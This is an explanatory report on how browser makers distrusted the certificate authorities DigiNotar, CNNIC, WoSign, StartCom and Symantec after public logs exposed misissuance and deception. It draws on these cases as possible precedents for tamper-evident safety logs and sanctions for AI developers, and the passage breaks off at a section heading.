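# Browser penalties for Symantec, WoSign and StartCom as precedents for sanctioning AI developers

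## How certificates, browser trust lists and public logs work

Certificate authorities (CAs) are companies that vouch, by signing a digital certificate, that a website's encryption key belongs to that site. Browser makers choose which CAs their software trusts. They can stop trusting a CA that breaks the rules, and visitors to its customers' sites then see an error page. Between 2015 and 2018, browser makers did this to WoSign of China, StartCom of Israel and Symantec of the United States, after public logs and outside researchers had exposed rule-breaking. Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates. No court or regulator ordered these penalties. The cases bear on who can punish a powerful company, and how, when a public record shows that it broke its rules, a question that now also comes up for companies building AI systems.

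### What a certificate proves

When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, it needs assurance that the public key it receives belongs to that site. Otherwise an attacker on the network could substitute another key and read the traffic. As *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) explains, the server sends a certificate, a document that binds its domain name to its public key and carries a CA's signature. The browser checks that signature with the CA's own public key, which comes in another certificate, and so on up a chain. The chain must end in a root certificate already held on the visitor's machine, in a collection called the root store. If it ends anywhere else, the check fails.

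By signing a certificate that names only a domain, the CA confirms that the applicant registered the domain or controls it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*. The CA does not check whether the applicant is honest, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it.

The browser also doesn't check which CA the site's owner uses. Any CA in the root store can therefore, by malice or by mistake, issue a working certificate for any site, even one that has never dealt with it. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018) puts the number of CAs in operation at more than 200. A bank that buys from the most careful CA is still exposed to the least careful, which is why *F-PKI* (Chuat and Krähenbühl, 2021) describes the system's security as defined by its weakest link. A site owner can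 publish a record naming the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its domain, but only CAs consult those records, and a rogue CA can ignore them.

Few of the people exposed to a bad CA can do anything about it. Web users don't choose or pay CAs. Site owners can stop paying their CA and switch to another, but this has no effect on the other CAs. Acting against a bad CA is therefore left to the companies that ship the root stores.

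### Root programs, rules and audits

A root program is the team at a browser or operating-system maker that decides which CAs its software trusts, and on what conditions. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) leaves these decisions to Google's "sole discretion". If a CA falls short of the policy, Chrome may remove it from the root store or accept only some of its certificates. Other companies' programs vary in openness. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, discusses CAs' applications to join its program on a public forum. Microsoft publishes detailed requirements but decides internally, and Apple publishes the least.

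Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla trust different sets of root certificates. In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues counted 432 in Microsoft's store, 159 in Apple's and 158 in Mozilla's, with only 123 common to all three. Yet the stores accept almost the same site certificates. Of roughly 585,000 examined, Microsoft's software accepted 585,595 and Mozilla's 584,854. The researchers attribute this to a small number of CAs issuing most certificates. Commercial pressure probably contributes too, since a shop has little use for a certificate that fails in one major browser. A CA therefore needs a place in every major root store, and any one of the large root programs can seriously damage it alone. Mozilla's decisions also affect Ubuntu and Android, which base their root stores on Mozilla's.

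The programs share a minimum set of rules, the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers agree on in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. The Forum adopted them in November 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules bind no CA until browser makers adopt and enforce them, so they depend on the threat of exclusion. The rules require a commercial CA to indemnify browser makers against claims over its certificates, but not when the claim arose because a browser showed a still-valid certificate as untrustworthy, as happens when a browser penalizes a CA.

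The central rule is that before issuing a certificate, the CA must verify that the applicant controls every domain name in it, using one of several listed methods. In one method, the CA gives the applicant a random value and then looks for it in the domain's DNS records, the public entries that direct traffic to a site. An outsider should not be able to change these records. Issuing a certificate in breach of the rules is called misissuance, even if no one is harmed.

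Independent auditors check each CA's compliance. Their audits must cover the CA's whole period of operation, with each audit covering no more than a year, and the CA must publish each report within three months of the end of the period it covers. Google's policy requires a full audit at least every 365 days, and Microsoft's *Audit requirements* require one annually. Under Google's policy, CAs must also disclose incidents on a public bug tracker, however minor they seem.

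### DigiNotar, 2011: outright removal

Yearly audits did not prevent a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, records that an independent auditor had examined the company every year against a European standard. In the summer of 2011, intruders got into its systems and issued fraudulent certificates, including one covering Google's domains. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, investigators from the security firm Fox-IT counted 531 certificates for 344 domain names, and about 300,000 Gmail accounts, mostly in Iran, appeared to have been compromised.

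DigiNotar had known about some of the rogue certificates for weeks. According to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*, a routine check on 19 July turned up 128 of them, and staff found another 129 the next day. DigiNotar revoked them but did not tell Mozilla, although some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root certificate from its software at the end of August, after the Google certificate came to light. Microsoft did the same for Windows, according to US-CERT's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

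In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Johnathan Nightingale, then director of Firefox engineering, called complete removal a last resort and gave three reasons for using it. DigiNotar had kept silent about the breach, nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates existed because the attackers had issued some without proper logging, and people were already using the certificates in attacks. He contrasted this with Comodo, a CA breached earlier the same year, which reported its nine bad certificates at once. Mozilla blocked those certificates and continued to trust Comodo. The comparison suggests that concealment weighed more than the breach itself, but it cannot settle the matter because Comodo was also far bigger, with nearly 12% of certificates in a 2013 count reproduced in *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem*.

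Mozilla's removal of DigiNotar from its trust list also affected sites that had done nothing wrong, and Mozilla (2011) told them to find another vendor. The Dutch government, which relied on DigiNotar for some of its own certificates, asked for an exemption, assuring Mozilla that a separate process had produced them. Mozilla agreed, but within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

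A commenter on the announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner without due process, at the expense of many innocent certificate holders. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in its products and that users who disagreed could switch browsers. This describes the legal position fairly, but it is a weaker answer to the certificate holders, who could not choose their visitors' browsers. DigiNotar's CA business did not survive.

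### What a public log adds

The DigiNotar breach showed that a CA's own records might not reveal which certificates it had issued. That breach and the one at Comodo led Google to create Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs of certificates that anyone can inspect.

According to the Certificate Transparency project, the CA first checks the applicant's right to the domain, then prepares a precertificate, which holds everything the final certificate will hold plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The precertificate is needed because the final certificate must carry evidence of logging, and a log can't give evidence about something it hasn't received. The CA sends the precertificate to one or more logs, which independent organisations run. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which shows when the log received the precertificate and is a signed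 promise to include the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. The CA embeds the SCTs in the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the site's owner. When someone visits the site, Chrome and Safari check for at least two SCTs. Since 15 June 2026, Google has also directly required CAs to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate.

A log operator cannot secretly alter or delete old entries. The log computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the entry changes. It then hashes these fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root hash, represents the whole log. The operator signs the root hash at intervals. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the root hash, so anyone who kept an earlier signed value can detect the change. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a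 billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the log's size.

Anyone can run a monitor, a server that regularly contacts the public logs, checks their consistency, and alerts a domain's owner when a new certificate for that domain appears.

A log entry shows that a certificate exists, which domain and key it names, which CA issued it, and when the log received it. The time of receipt matters because the CA itself sets the certificate's notBefore date. A mismatch between the two dates later helped to prove that WoSign had backdated certificates. The entry does not show whether the CA did the domain check, which happens before logging. A log accepts an impostor's certificate for a bank's domain just as it accepts the bank's own, and usually only the bank knows which certificates it ordered. By the time someone discovers the impostor's certificate,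 an attacker may already have used it. Chuat and Krähenbühl also note that transparency does not settle how to respond, and that cancelling everything a careless CA has issued would make countless innocent websites unavailable.

### CNNIC, 2015: existing customers keep their certificates

Google and Mozilla faced that difficulty in the spring of 2015. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs China's .cn domain, also operated a CA, and it had delegated signing power to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. MCS used it to create unauthorised certificates for Google's domains. Both browser makers stopped trusting new CNNIC certificates but continued to accept existing ones. Google accepted them for a limited time, using a published list, while Mozilla rejected only certificates with a notBefore date of 1 April 2015 or later. Distrust from a cut-off date deprives the CA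 of future sales but lets its customers replace their certificates on their usual schedule.

Mozilla's version relied on a date that the CA itself fills in, so a dishonest CA could forge it. When a commenter on the 2011 DigiNotar announcement asked whether such dates could be forged, Veditz conceded that an attacker with a signing certificate could do it. Chrome's present policy avoids the problem by using the date in the SCT. The transition has also become shorter. The limit that took effect in 2018 let certificates last up to 825 days. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026, and it is due to fall to 47 in 2029. After a cut-off today, the CA's remaining trusted certificates would therefore all expire in under seven months.

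Both DigiNotar and CNNIC were small issuers. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* states that no CA which Mozilla removed or distrusted after an incident between 2008 and mid-2017 was among the ten largest. StartCom, which Mozilla had begun to distrust in 2016, is an exception, since the paper's own table ranks it seventh among issuers in Google's log, but it accounted for only 0.71% of certificates. The early removals give little guidance on what happens when the offender is a company that much of the web depends on.

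### AI safety logs

An AI safety log would be a public, tamper-evident record of an AI developer's safety steps, such as tests run and release decisions. The rules for judging that record would come partly from the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If a developer had to log a fingerprint of its test report before releasing a model, outsiders could verify that the report existed before the release and that nobody had altered it since. They could not tell from the log whether the tests were any good, much as a CT log does not record the domain check.

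As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to keep such a log. Developers publish safety frameworks, test results and incident reports, but largely on their own websites, where they choose what to include and can revise it later. Browser makers have punished companies on the evidence of public logs, but nobody has yet been able to do the same to an AI developer, so any lesson from the certificate cases applies to AI developers only by analogy.

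## WoSign and StartCom: backdated certificates and a hidden purchase, 2015 to 2018

WoSign spent much of August and September 2016 disputing what it had done. By October, Mozilla had concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a security deadline and had bought StartCom without disclosing the purchase. The firmest evidence about the dates came from public logs. Almost all the other evidence came from customers who happened to find faults, a security firm that tested a new service, and investigators who read company registers.

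### The SHA-1 deadline

A CA signs a hash of a certificate, so an attacker who built two certificates with the same hash could move the CA's signature from a harmless one to a forged one. For years CAs computed the hash with the SHA-1 algorithm, which had become too weak to rely on. The Baseline Requirements therefore banned CAs from issuing new SHA-1 certificates starting 1 January 2016, and CAs moved to a stronger algorithm, SHA-256.

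Some customers wanted to keep using SHA-1 for longer because old software, including early versions of Windows XP, could not read SHA-256 certificates. Erwann Abalea described a legitimate exception process for them in the replies to *WoSign and StartCom* by Gervase Markham (2016), who investigated the case for Mozilla. Customers had to show that the systems they served would be ready for SHA-256 by the end of 2016. The process involved a public review and took about two weeks.

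A browser cannot observe when a CA signed a certificate, so it enforces the ban by reading the notBefore date, which the CA writes, and rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated 2016 or later. A CA could therefore sign a SHA-1 certificate in 2016, date it December 2015, and the browser would accept it. Firefox began enforcing the ban this way in version 48, released on 1 August 2016, after Mozilla had withdrawn an earlier attempt that broke too many websites.

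### The proof from the logs

Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, a public list of the evidence, gives three examples that prove WoSign backdated certificates. One, for the site my.xbniao.com, has a notBefore date of 20 December 2015, 07:48 GMT, but it contains an SCT (a log's signed and dated receipt) from 18 January 2016, 05:33 GMT.

The log could not have issued that receipt before 18 January. The receipt is inside the certificate and covered by the CA's signature, so nobody could have added it later without breaking the signature. WoSign must therefore have signed the certificate on or after 18 January, at least 17 days into the ban and almost 29 days after the date it had written in the certificate. This assumes the log's clock was accurate, which WoSign's published defence did not dispute. The other two certificates, for yffsc.com and congfubao.com, have December dates but receipts from 4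 and 5 January.

Three more certificates had notBefore dates of 20 December and SCTs of 31 December. Their notBefore dates were false too, but the SCTs don't show that WoSign signed them after the deadline, so the logs alone proved only three breaches of the ban. Most of WoSign's SHA-1 certificates had no embedded SCT, so investigators had to look for patterns in them.

Investigators examined a template that WoSign had used for some SHA-1 certificates since May 2015. Its certificates were recognisable because they all expired at the same moment in December 2016. Investigators collected 939 of them. Almost all had notBefore dates on working days in China, which suggests that staff issued them by hand. Only 13 were dated on a Saturday and 66 on a Sunday. Four of the Sunday certificates were dated 6 September 2015, which was a working day in China. The other 62 were dated 20 December 2015, an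 ordinary Sunday. Their times ranged across the whole day, as they might if a program had replaced the date and left the time alone.

Some of the suspect certificates had a SHA-256 counterpart for the same site. For congfubao.com, the signed certificate timestamp in the counterpart was 17 seconds later than the one in the backdated certificate, and the counterpart's notBefore date was 5 January. The simplest explanation is that WoSign issued both certificates that day and backdated one of them. Mozilla put the total at 67 backdated certificates, give or take a few.

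### WoSign's defence and its admission

In its report of 16 September 2016, WoSign (2016) reviewed 64 suspect certificates individually and admitted misissuing only eight SHA-1 certificates, all of which it blamed on software faults. It said six came from orders that customers had placed before the deadline but not completed until January, when a bug sent a half-finished SHA-1 version to the logs along with its SHA-256 replacement. These are probably the six certificates with embedded SCTs. Outside testers obtained the other two by exploiting a bug. Of the remaining certificates, WoSign said nine were legitimately issued by 31 December and 47 were normal SHA-1 orders, some from customers who returned months later for a SHA-256 certificate.

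The company also quoted an email of 30 December 2015 in which its chief executive, Richard Wang, told staff that the system could issue no SHA-1 certificates after that day, "NO EXCEPTION!" It said its records showed no unusual number of certificates for 20 December.

WoSign's explanation is partly plausible. An order delayed from December to January could produce a certificate with an old date and a new SCT, although WoSign would still have broken the ban by signing it in January. Repeat customers could explain why some sites had two certificates. Neither explains why 62 certificates from a template that staff used on working days all carried the date of one Sunday. WoSign also said it had found the bug on 18 January, seven months before Mozilla began its public inquiry.

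Three weeks later the company gave up this defence. *WoSign* (Markham, 2016) summarises its updated report of 7 October, in which the company admitted to issuing 64 backdated SHA-1 certificates. Staff had built a pathway for issuing them and used it on purpose, and bugs had sometimes triggered it by mistake.

WoSign also admitted that StartCom had misissued certificates for Tyro, a payments company, with Wang's approval. The Tyro certificates show how outsiders could date a certificate without an SCT. On 2 June 2016, an Australian trade blog published a notice warning Tyro's customers that its current certificate would expire on 6 June and that tills running older versions of Windows XP could not accept the new one. Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo inferred that StartCom had not issued the SHA-1 certificate by then, since Tyro would otherwise have had little reason to warn anyone.

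### What people reported

The case began with faults that outsiders came across. *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016) opened the public discussion on 24 August with three of them. Intentional backdating was not yet among the charges. When the certificates from the third incident came up, an employee of DigiCert, another CA, suggested giving WoSign the benefit of the doubt.

From January to April 2015, WoSign let applicants for its free certificates choose which port, or numbered communication channel, it used to check that they controlled a site. Any ordinary user of a shared machine can open a port numbered above 1024, so passing a check through such a port is weak evidence that the applicant controls the site. A researcher opened one numbered above 50,000 and obtained a certificate for a university. Google passed the report on to WoSign, which by its own account fixed the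 fault in little over an hour. Mozilla only learned of it in 2016. The practice broke no written rule at the time, but Mozilla thought any competent CA should have known better.

The other domain-checking fault was worse. In June 2015, Stephen Schrauger was applying for a certificate for med.ucf.edu, part of a university's site, and by mistake also asked for www.ucf.edu. WoSign approved both. To test the fault, he used a page he controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and obtained a certificate for github.com. WoSign later traced the problem to two bugs, one that gave anyone who controlled a subdomain a certificate for the whole domain and another that let applicants add any domain after the check. It counted 33 certificates wrongly issued because of these bugs.

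WoSign caught the GitHub certificate the next day, because "github" was on its list of sensitive names, and revoked it. It did not search for other cases. The bugs stayed in place until an unrelated update in August 2015, and the university certificate was still valid almost a year after Schrauger obtained it. A log entry for that certificate would have looked like any other, so the discovery depended on an applicant noticing that he had received a certificate he should not have.

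The third fault linked WoSign to StartCom. In June 2016 Computest, a security firm, examined StartEncrypt, StartCom's new service for issuing certificates automatically. When Computest's researcher changed one value in the request from "2" to "1", the certificate came from WoSign instead of StartCom. The firm obtained two such certificates that month, both signed with SHA-1 and dated 20 December 2015. WoSign explained that this was the day it had stopped using the code. Mozilla then wanted to know how StartCom came to be running code that WoSign had abandoned. Thijs Alkemade of Computest, who had seen the system produce the false date, later supplied much of the log evidence of backdating.

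### The purchase of StartCom

Mozilla's policy required CAs to disclose changes of ownership, because a browser maker approves the people who run a CA as well as its key, and a buyer could otherwise acquire trusted status without being examined. WoSign had not told Mozilla that it owned StartCom. According to Mozilla, when Wang was asked about the connection on 2 September 2016, he replied that they were "two independent company", one registered in China and one in Israel.

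Company records contradicted Wang. Hong Kong filings listed him as the only director of a StartCom holding company that WoSign wholly owned. That company in turn owned StartCom's British company. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed to Mozilla that Israeli records dated the final transaction, which gave WoSign full ownership of StartCom, to 1 November 2015. Wang maintained that the deal was still unfinished and that an announcement would follow. On 19 September 2016, WoSign issued a press release describing an "equity investment" in StartCom. Mozilla called this economical with the truth, since WoSign owned all of StartCom. It also accused WoSign of trying to suppress information about the transfer.

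Certificate records showed StartCom using much of WoSign's issuing system, which gave some support to the claim that WoSign had bought it. Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld later found in *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) that StartCom had vouched for WoSign certificates since at least 2006. But CAs often do business with one another, and one sometimes runs another's systems under contract, so these technical links could not prove who owned StartCom.

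### Auditors who missed the faults

Ernst & Young Hong Kong audited WoSign. In April 2015 Google warned WoSign about rule violations affecting most of its recent certificates. For example, WoSign had put an advertisement in the field that should identify the customer. It later counted 15,211 certificates containing the advertisement. Google remarked that a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems. The next audit did not mention the port fault or the domain bugs either. Wang said these flaws were too technical for most auditors to find.

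The auditors did report two problems that WoSign had disclosed to them. WoSign had issued 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that expired later than the rules recommended, and 392 certificates that shared serial numbers with others. This suggests that the audit largely recorded what management volunteered. Mozilla held that a CA has a duty to inform its auditor, and WoSign conceded that it should have told its auditor about the port fault. WoSign was therefore partly to blame for the auditors' silence.

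The outdated software on WoSign's servers is harder to excuse. WoSign's own incident report included a screenshot of output from one of its checking servers. From it, Paul Pearce, an outsider, noticed that a program on the server apparently dated from December 2011, although the audit standard required recommended security patches to be applied within six months. Mozilla expected a paid auditor to find such problems on site.

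### Mozilla's penalty

Mozilla set out its decision in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (24 October 2016). It based the decision on deception as well as technical failures. Representatives of both companies had denied the backdating and the purchase until the evidence was overwhelming. Mozilla added that it could respond the same way to any other CA that deceived it to a similar degree.

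The main measure was for Firefox to reject, starting with version 51, any certificate from the two companies with a notBefore date after 21 October 2016. Existing certificates continued to work. The 13 October draft of Kathleen Wilson's *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016), which preceded the announcement, mentioned both 1 and 21 October. One participant wanted the earlier date because WoSign had already stopped issuing its basic certificates at the end of September. Markham preferred the later one so that nobody who had just obtained a certificate would find it useless within months.

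This cut-off relied on a date that the CA itself writes, as did Mozilla's cut-off for CNNIC, which Wilson cited as the precedent. WoSign had already falsified such dates and could have done so again by dating a certificate sold in November to early October. Mozilla could instead have listed the domains whose existing certificates would stay trusted, but Wilson wrote that it preferred not to, given the number of certificates and the timescales. It could also have relied on log timestamps. Matt Palmer had proposed in August that browsers treat a WoSign certificate's earliest SCT as its real date and reject any certificate without one, but Firefox did not yet check SCTs.

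Mozilla instead backed the cut-off with a threat to immediately and permanently stop trusting the affected roots if it discovered further backdating "by any means". WoSign could then have gained a few extra sales only by risking every certificate it had sold. Much of the monitoring was already possible, because WoSign had tried to restore confidence by publishing 101,485 certificates from 2015 and 94,073 from the first half of 2016 in the logs. An old-looking certificate missing from those entries would have stood out. When a forum participant asked how Mozilla would detect new cases, Markham joked that "you can't expect us to give away all our secrets". Carrying out the threat, though, would have left every remaining customer without a working certificate because of something the CA had done.

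The announcement contained four further measures:

- **Blocklist.** Mozilla added the known backdated certificates to OneCRL, the list of revoked certificates that it distributes to Firefox. Wilson, in *Distrust new certs chaining up to current WoSign/StartCom roots*, asked engineers to carry out both this and the cut-off. Markham supplied the entries: the 64 WoSign certificates and the two that StartCom had issued to Tyro.
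- **Auditor.** Mozilla would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong. Markham described the ban as permanent and worldwide, but limited to that branch. Asked why Mozilla did not ban the whole firm, he answered that global audit brands consist of separate local firms, and that problems elsewhere might justify a wider ban.
- **Removal of the roots.** Mozilla would remove the old root certificates altogether at some later point, possibly at any time after March 2017 unless the companies had new roots accepted. The draft had allowed existing certificates to expire first, which could have taken 39 months.
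- **Reserved powers.** Mozilla kept the right to take further or different action.

Both companies could apply again with new root certificates. Under Wilson's draft, WoSign would have to wait until at least 1 June 2017. It would also have to fix its processes, publish rules forbidding backdating by more than a day, pass a full audit by a different auditor, and record every certificate in at least one log run by Google and one run by neither Google nor WoSign. Stefan Paletta, a participant in the discussion, asked why a strict audit would suffice in a year but not immediately, and wondered whether the wait was a punishment meant to deter others. Markham replied that WoSign needed to rebuild much of its technology and that a short wait would tempt it to rush.

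Mozilla compromised on StartCom. It set the same cut-off for both companies but would let StartCom return earlier if it could prove that WoSign controlled neither its people nor its code. Qihoo 360, the Chinese parent company, had offered to separate the two businesses and remove Wang as WoSign's chief executive, and it asked Mozilla to judge them separately. Markham was sympathetic because he thought StartCom had been reasonably well run before the purchase. Ryan Sleevi of Google objected that a company could put its risky certificates in a subsidiary, share everything with it, and lose only the subsidiary when someone found out. He also asked whether Mozilla was holding Symantec, which had also misissued certificates, to the same standard. Markham replied that WoSign had issued certificates to the wrong people and had provably lied, and that he had seen neither in Symantec's case.

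A Mozilla test that autumn found 32 websites that the cut-off would break, because the companies were still issuing certificates that the new Firefox would refuse. A StartCom representative wrote on the engineering page that the company was losing customers, projects and contracts but could not stop issuing certificates. Wilson responded to the test results by saying that those sites would simply need new certificates.

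### Chrome's measures

Google announced its decision a week after Mozilla and set the same cut-off, 21 October, starting with Chrome 56 (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Google differed from Mozilla on older certificates, which Chrome went on accepting only if they met its logging requirements or belonged to a limited set of known customers' domains. Google said it could not trust every existing certificate and still protect users from further misissuance.

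This made backdating less useful, because a newly backdated certificate had to either carry an SCT, which would reveal its true date, or belong to a customer on the list. But some site owners with honestly issued certificates immediately lost access to Chrome's users, while Firefox still accepted their sites. The list favoured popular sites, since Google based it on a ranking of the million most visited.

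Google then shortened the list over several versions of Chrome and dropped it in Chrome 61, which reached the general public in mid-September 2017 (Google, 2017). From then on, Chrome rejected every certificate from either company, whatever its date. Site owners had had almost eleven months since the first announcement to switch. Hiller and colleagues report that Mozilla removed the roots in January 2018 and that Apple and Microsoft took similar action. Apple had moved first, with a cut-off of 19 September 2016, as a participant in Mozilla's discussion noted.

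### Certinomis and the way round the cut-off

In April 2017 StartCom found another way to sell trusted certificates when Certinomis, a CA that all the major browsers trusted, cross-signed an intermediate certificate that StartCom had created a few days earlier. A CA cross-signs another CA's certificate by signing a second copy of it with its own key, so browsers can follow either chain of signatures. New CAs commonly start this way while they wait for browser makers to accept their own roots.

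Firefox applied its cut-off to any chain containing one of the listed WoSign or StartCom root names. The new chain ran from the customer's certificate through StartCom's intermediate to the Certinomis root, and contained none of those names. David Keeler, the engineer who wrote the check, had explained in October 2016 that a certificate would pass if it had a path without any of the listed names. Mozilla had worded its rule to catch copies of the old roots, but the rule could not stop another trusted CA from signing a new StartCom certificate.

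StartCom's access lasted about six months. Mozilla added the cross-signed certificate to OneCRL in September 2017, Google also blocked it, and Certinomis revoked it a month after Mozilla acted. Hiller and colleagues found 11 certificates that had benefited and saw only a few connections that used them. Their data came mainly from North American universities and research networks, so the real number may be higher, but the practical damage seems to have been small. Browser makers stopped trusting Certinomis in mid-2019 because of this episode and other failings.

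Comodo and the Polish CA Certum had been more careful. Both had cross-signed WoSign certificates before the penalty, and they revoked those signatures in 2016. Some forum participants had expected cross-signing to serve as a safeguard. Schrauger, the applicant who found the domain bugs, had suggested that any CA willing to vouch for WoSign or StartCom would audit it first. The Certinomis case showed that browser makers could not rely much on this safeguard.

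### How the two businesses ended

Neither company regained the browsers' trust. StartCom announced in November 2017 that it would close, and it stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018. WoSign renamed itself WoTrus and went on selling certificates issued under other CAs' roots.

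## Symantec, 2015 to 2017: first penalties and the second discovery

In 2015, Google caught Symantec issuing an unauthorised certificate for google.com. The penalty was mild, as Symantec's certificates would keep working if the company recorded new ones in public logs from June 2016. While Mozilla was deciding how to punish WoSign in 2016, Ryan Sleevi of Google asked whether Mozilla was holding Symantec to the same standard. In January 2017, the public logs exposed a second, larger failure by Symantec.

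### The test certificates of 2015

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, issued an Extended Validation (EV) precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. For EV certificates, the CA also checks the customer's legal identity. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since the start of that year, and Google found the precertificate in the logs. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days later.

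Symantec explained the incident on 2 October in its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015). Staff who tested its products had used an internal tool to request certificates for domains that Symantec did not own, and colleagues who should have refused the requests approved them. After what it called an exhaustive review of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995, the company found 23 improper ones. Six were for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera, and ten for three organisations it did not name. Symantec dismissed three employees. It maintained that nobody had been at risk, because the tool destroyed each private key and an impostor cannot use a certificate without its key.

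Google then searched the logs itself. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work". Symantec reopened its investigation and on 12 October reported 164 more certificates, for domains belonging to 76 owners. It also reported 2,548 certificates for unregistered domains. (Sleevi gave 2,458, probably by swapping two digits.) The Baseline Requirements had allowed certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, and Symantec had not updated its testing rules when the requirements changed.

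The new lists had errors too. Wilson (2015) opened a discussion on Mozilla's forum, *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, in which Rob Stradling of Comodo counted 184 different certificates on the list of 164. Another participant noticed that one of them was in use on a public Australian website, although Symantec had said that its test certificates never left its control. Symantec answered that the site's owner had agreed to the test and that the certificate did not need to be on the list. It later said that four others Stradling had asked about were properly issued. Symantec had first missed improper certificates and then reported proper ones, so it apparently could not reliably use its own records to tell them apart.

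### Google's penalties of October 2015

Google's main complaint on 28 October was that Symantec could not establish the extent of a long-running problem even after a warning and an audit. It imposed several requirements:

- From 1 June 2016, every certificate that Symantec itself issued had to meet Chrome's CT policy. Otherwise Chrome's users might see an error page.
- Symantec had to explain publicly why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and give the cause of each breach of the rules.
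- It had to send Google a dated plan for correcting each failure, which it could keep confidential.
- After the corrections, it had to pass a readiness assessment, meaning an audit of its condition at a single point in time, against three standards from WebTrust, an audit scheme for CAs.
- An outside security audit had to test Symantec's claim that the tool never exposed private keys to employees. It also had to establish whether employees could have used the tool to get certificates for keys they controlled, and whether the company's internal logs were safe from tampering.

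Mozilla copied most of this in November 2015. Wilson left out the separate readiness assessment, which would probably have duplicated Symantec's annual audit. He also doubted that the company would add much to its report. One participant had suggested making Symantec warn customers at renewal that it had broken the rules and that their certificates might stop working early. Wilson rejected this because customers could do nothing useful with the warning, and another CA might be no safer. The warning would have been accurate, though, since browsers later rejected Symantec certificates that had not yet expired.

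Symantec did not present compulsory logging to its customers as a penalty. In May 2016 it emailed them that Google was requiring the publication of "all SSL/TLS certificates". Stradling (2016), in *Symantec claim*, called this extremely misleading. As far as he knew, Google had ordered only Symantec and CNNIC to log certificates other than EV certificates. Sleevi confirmed that Google's order to Symantec covered new certificates from CAs that Symantec operated, under any of its brands, but not those from independent organisations whose CAs Symantec had cross-signed. A Symantec employee replied that the company had not meant to confuse anyone.

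The readiness assessment went well, and Symantec sent browser makers clean audit reports in September 2016. By then its Korean partner, CrossCert, had issued the first of a new series of improper certificates. The 2015 corrections had concentrated on Symantec's own tool and staff, but compulsory logging covered every certificate that Symantec's CAs issued, no matter who approved it.

### CrossCert, January 2017

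On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate management company SSLMate, reported suspicious certificates to Mozilla's forum. Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied the report into Mozilla's bug tracker. Ayer had found four certificates for example.com, issued on 14 July 2016, which the domain's owner, ICANN, confirmed it had not authorised. He had also found certificates for domains containing the word "test". Two of these each covered eleven domains, including test.com and test1.com, most of which had unrelated owners. The customer details were plainly invented, with organisations called "1" and "12". Many more certificates named an organisation called "test" in "test", Korea.

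Ayer's search of the logs found roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs (Medin, 2017, *Symantec Response T*). Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, one of four outside companies it allowed to check customers and issue certificates in its name. In its report of 26 January, Symantec (2017) dated 21 of the 127 to 2010–2012 and the other 106 to July 2016–January 2017.

Compulsory logging almost certainly led to the discovery of those 106 certificates. CrossCert issued them after the logging order took effect, from CAs that Symantec operated. Mozilla classed the case as involving organisation-validated certificates, a type that Chrome did not yet require other CAs to log. Ayer's slides on Certificate Transparency gave October 2017 as the planned date for a general requirement. Some of the 106 might have been logged without the order, because Symantec had promised in October 2015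 to log all its types of certificate, but that promise was also a response to the scandal. The 21 older certificates predate the order and must have reached the logs some other way.

Logging alone didn't alert anyone to the example.com certificates, which had been in the logs for six months before Ayer reported them. His search was easy because CrossCert habitually wrote "test" in the customer details. Nobody could tell from a certificate that CrossCert was responsible, because CrossCert had no issuing CA of its own.

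CrossCert had begun offering customers trial certificates, and it put "test" in the organisation field so that customers could easily identify them when asking for revocation. After the 2015 scandal, Symantec had added a check that stopped orders containing that word, but CrossCert's managers overrode it. Symantec admitted that it never reviewed the records of such overrides. It had not retrained its partners after 2015 either, because the scandal "pertained to a tool they could not access".

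Symantec suspended CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's report. The next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid, and in February it announced that it was ending the partner programme. In SearchSecurity's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*, Ayer said that a CA should never let partners do domain checks, and that a CA that outsources them also outsources its reputation.

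### What 127 and 30,000 count

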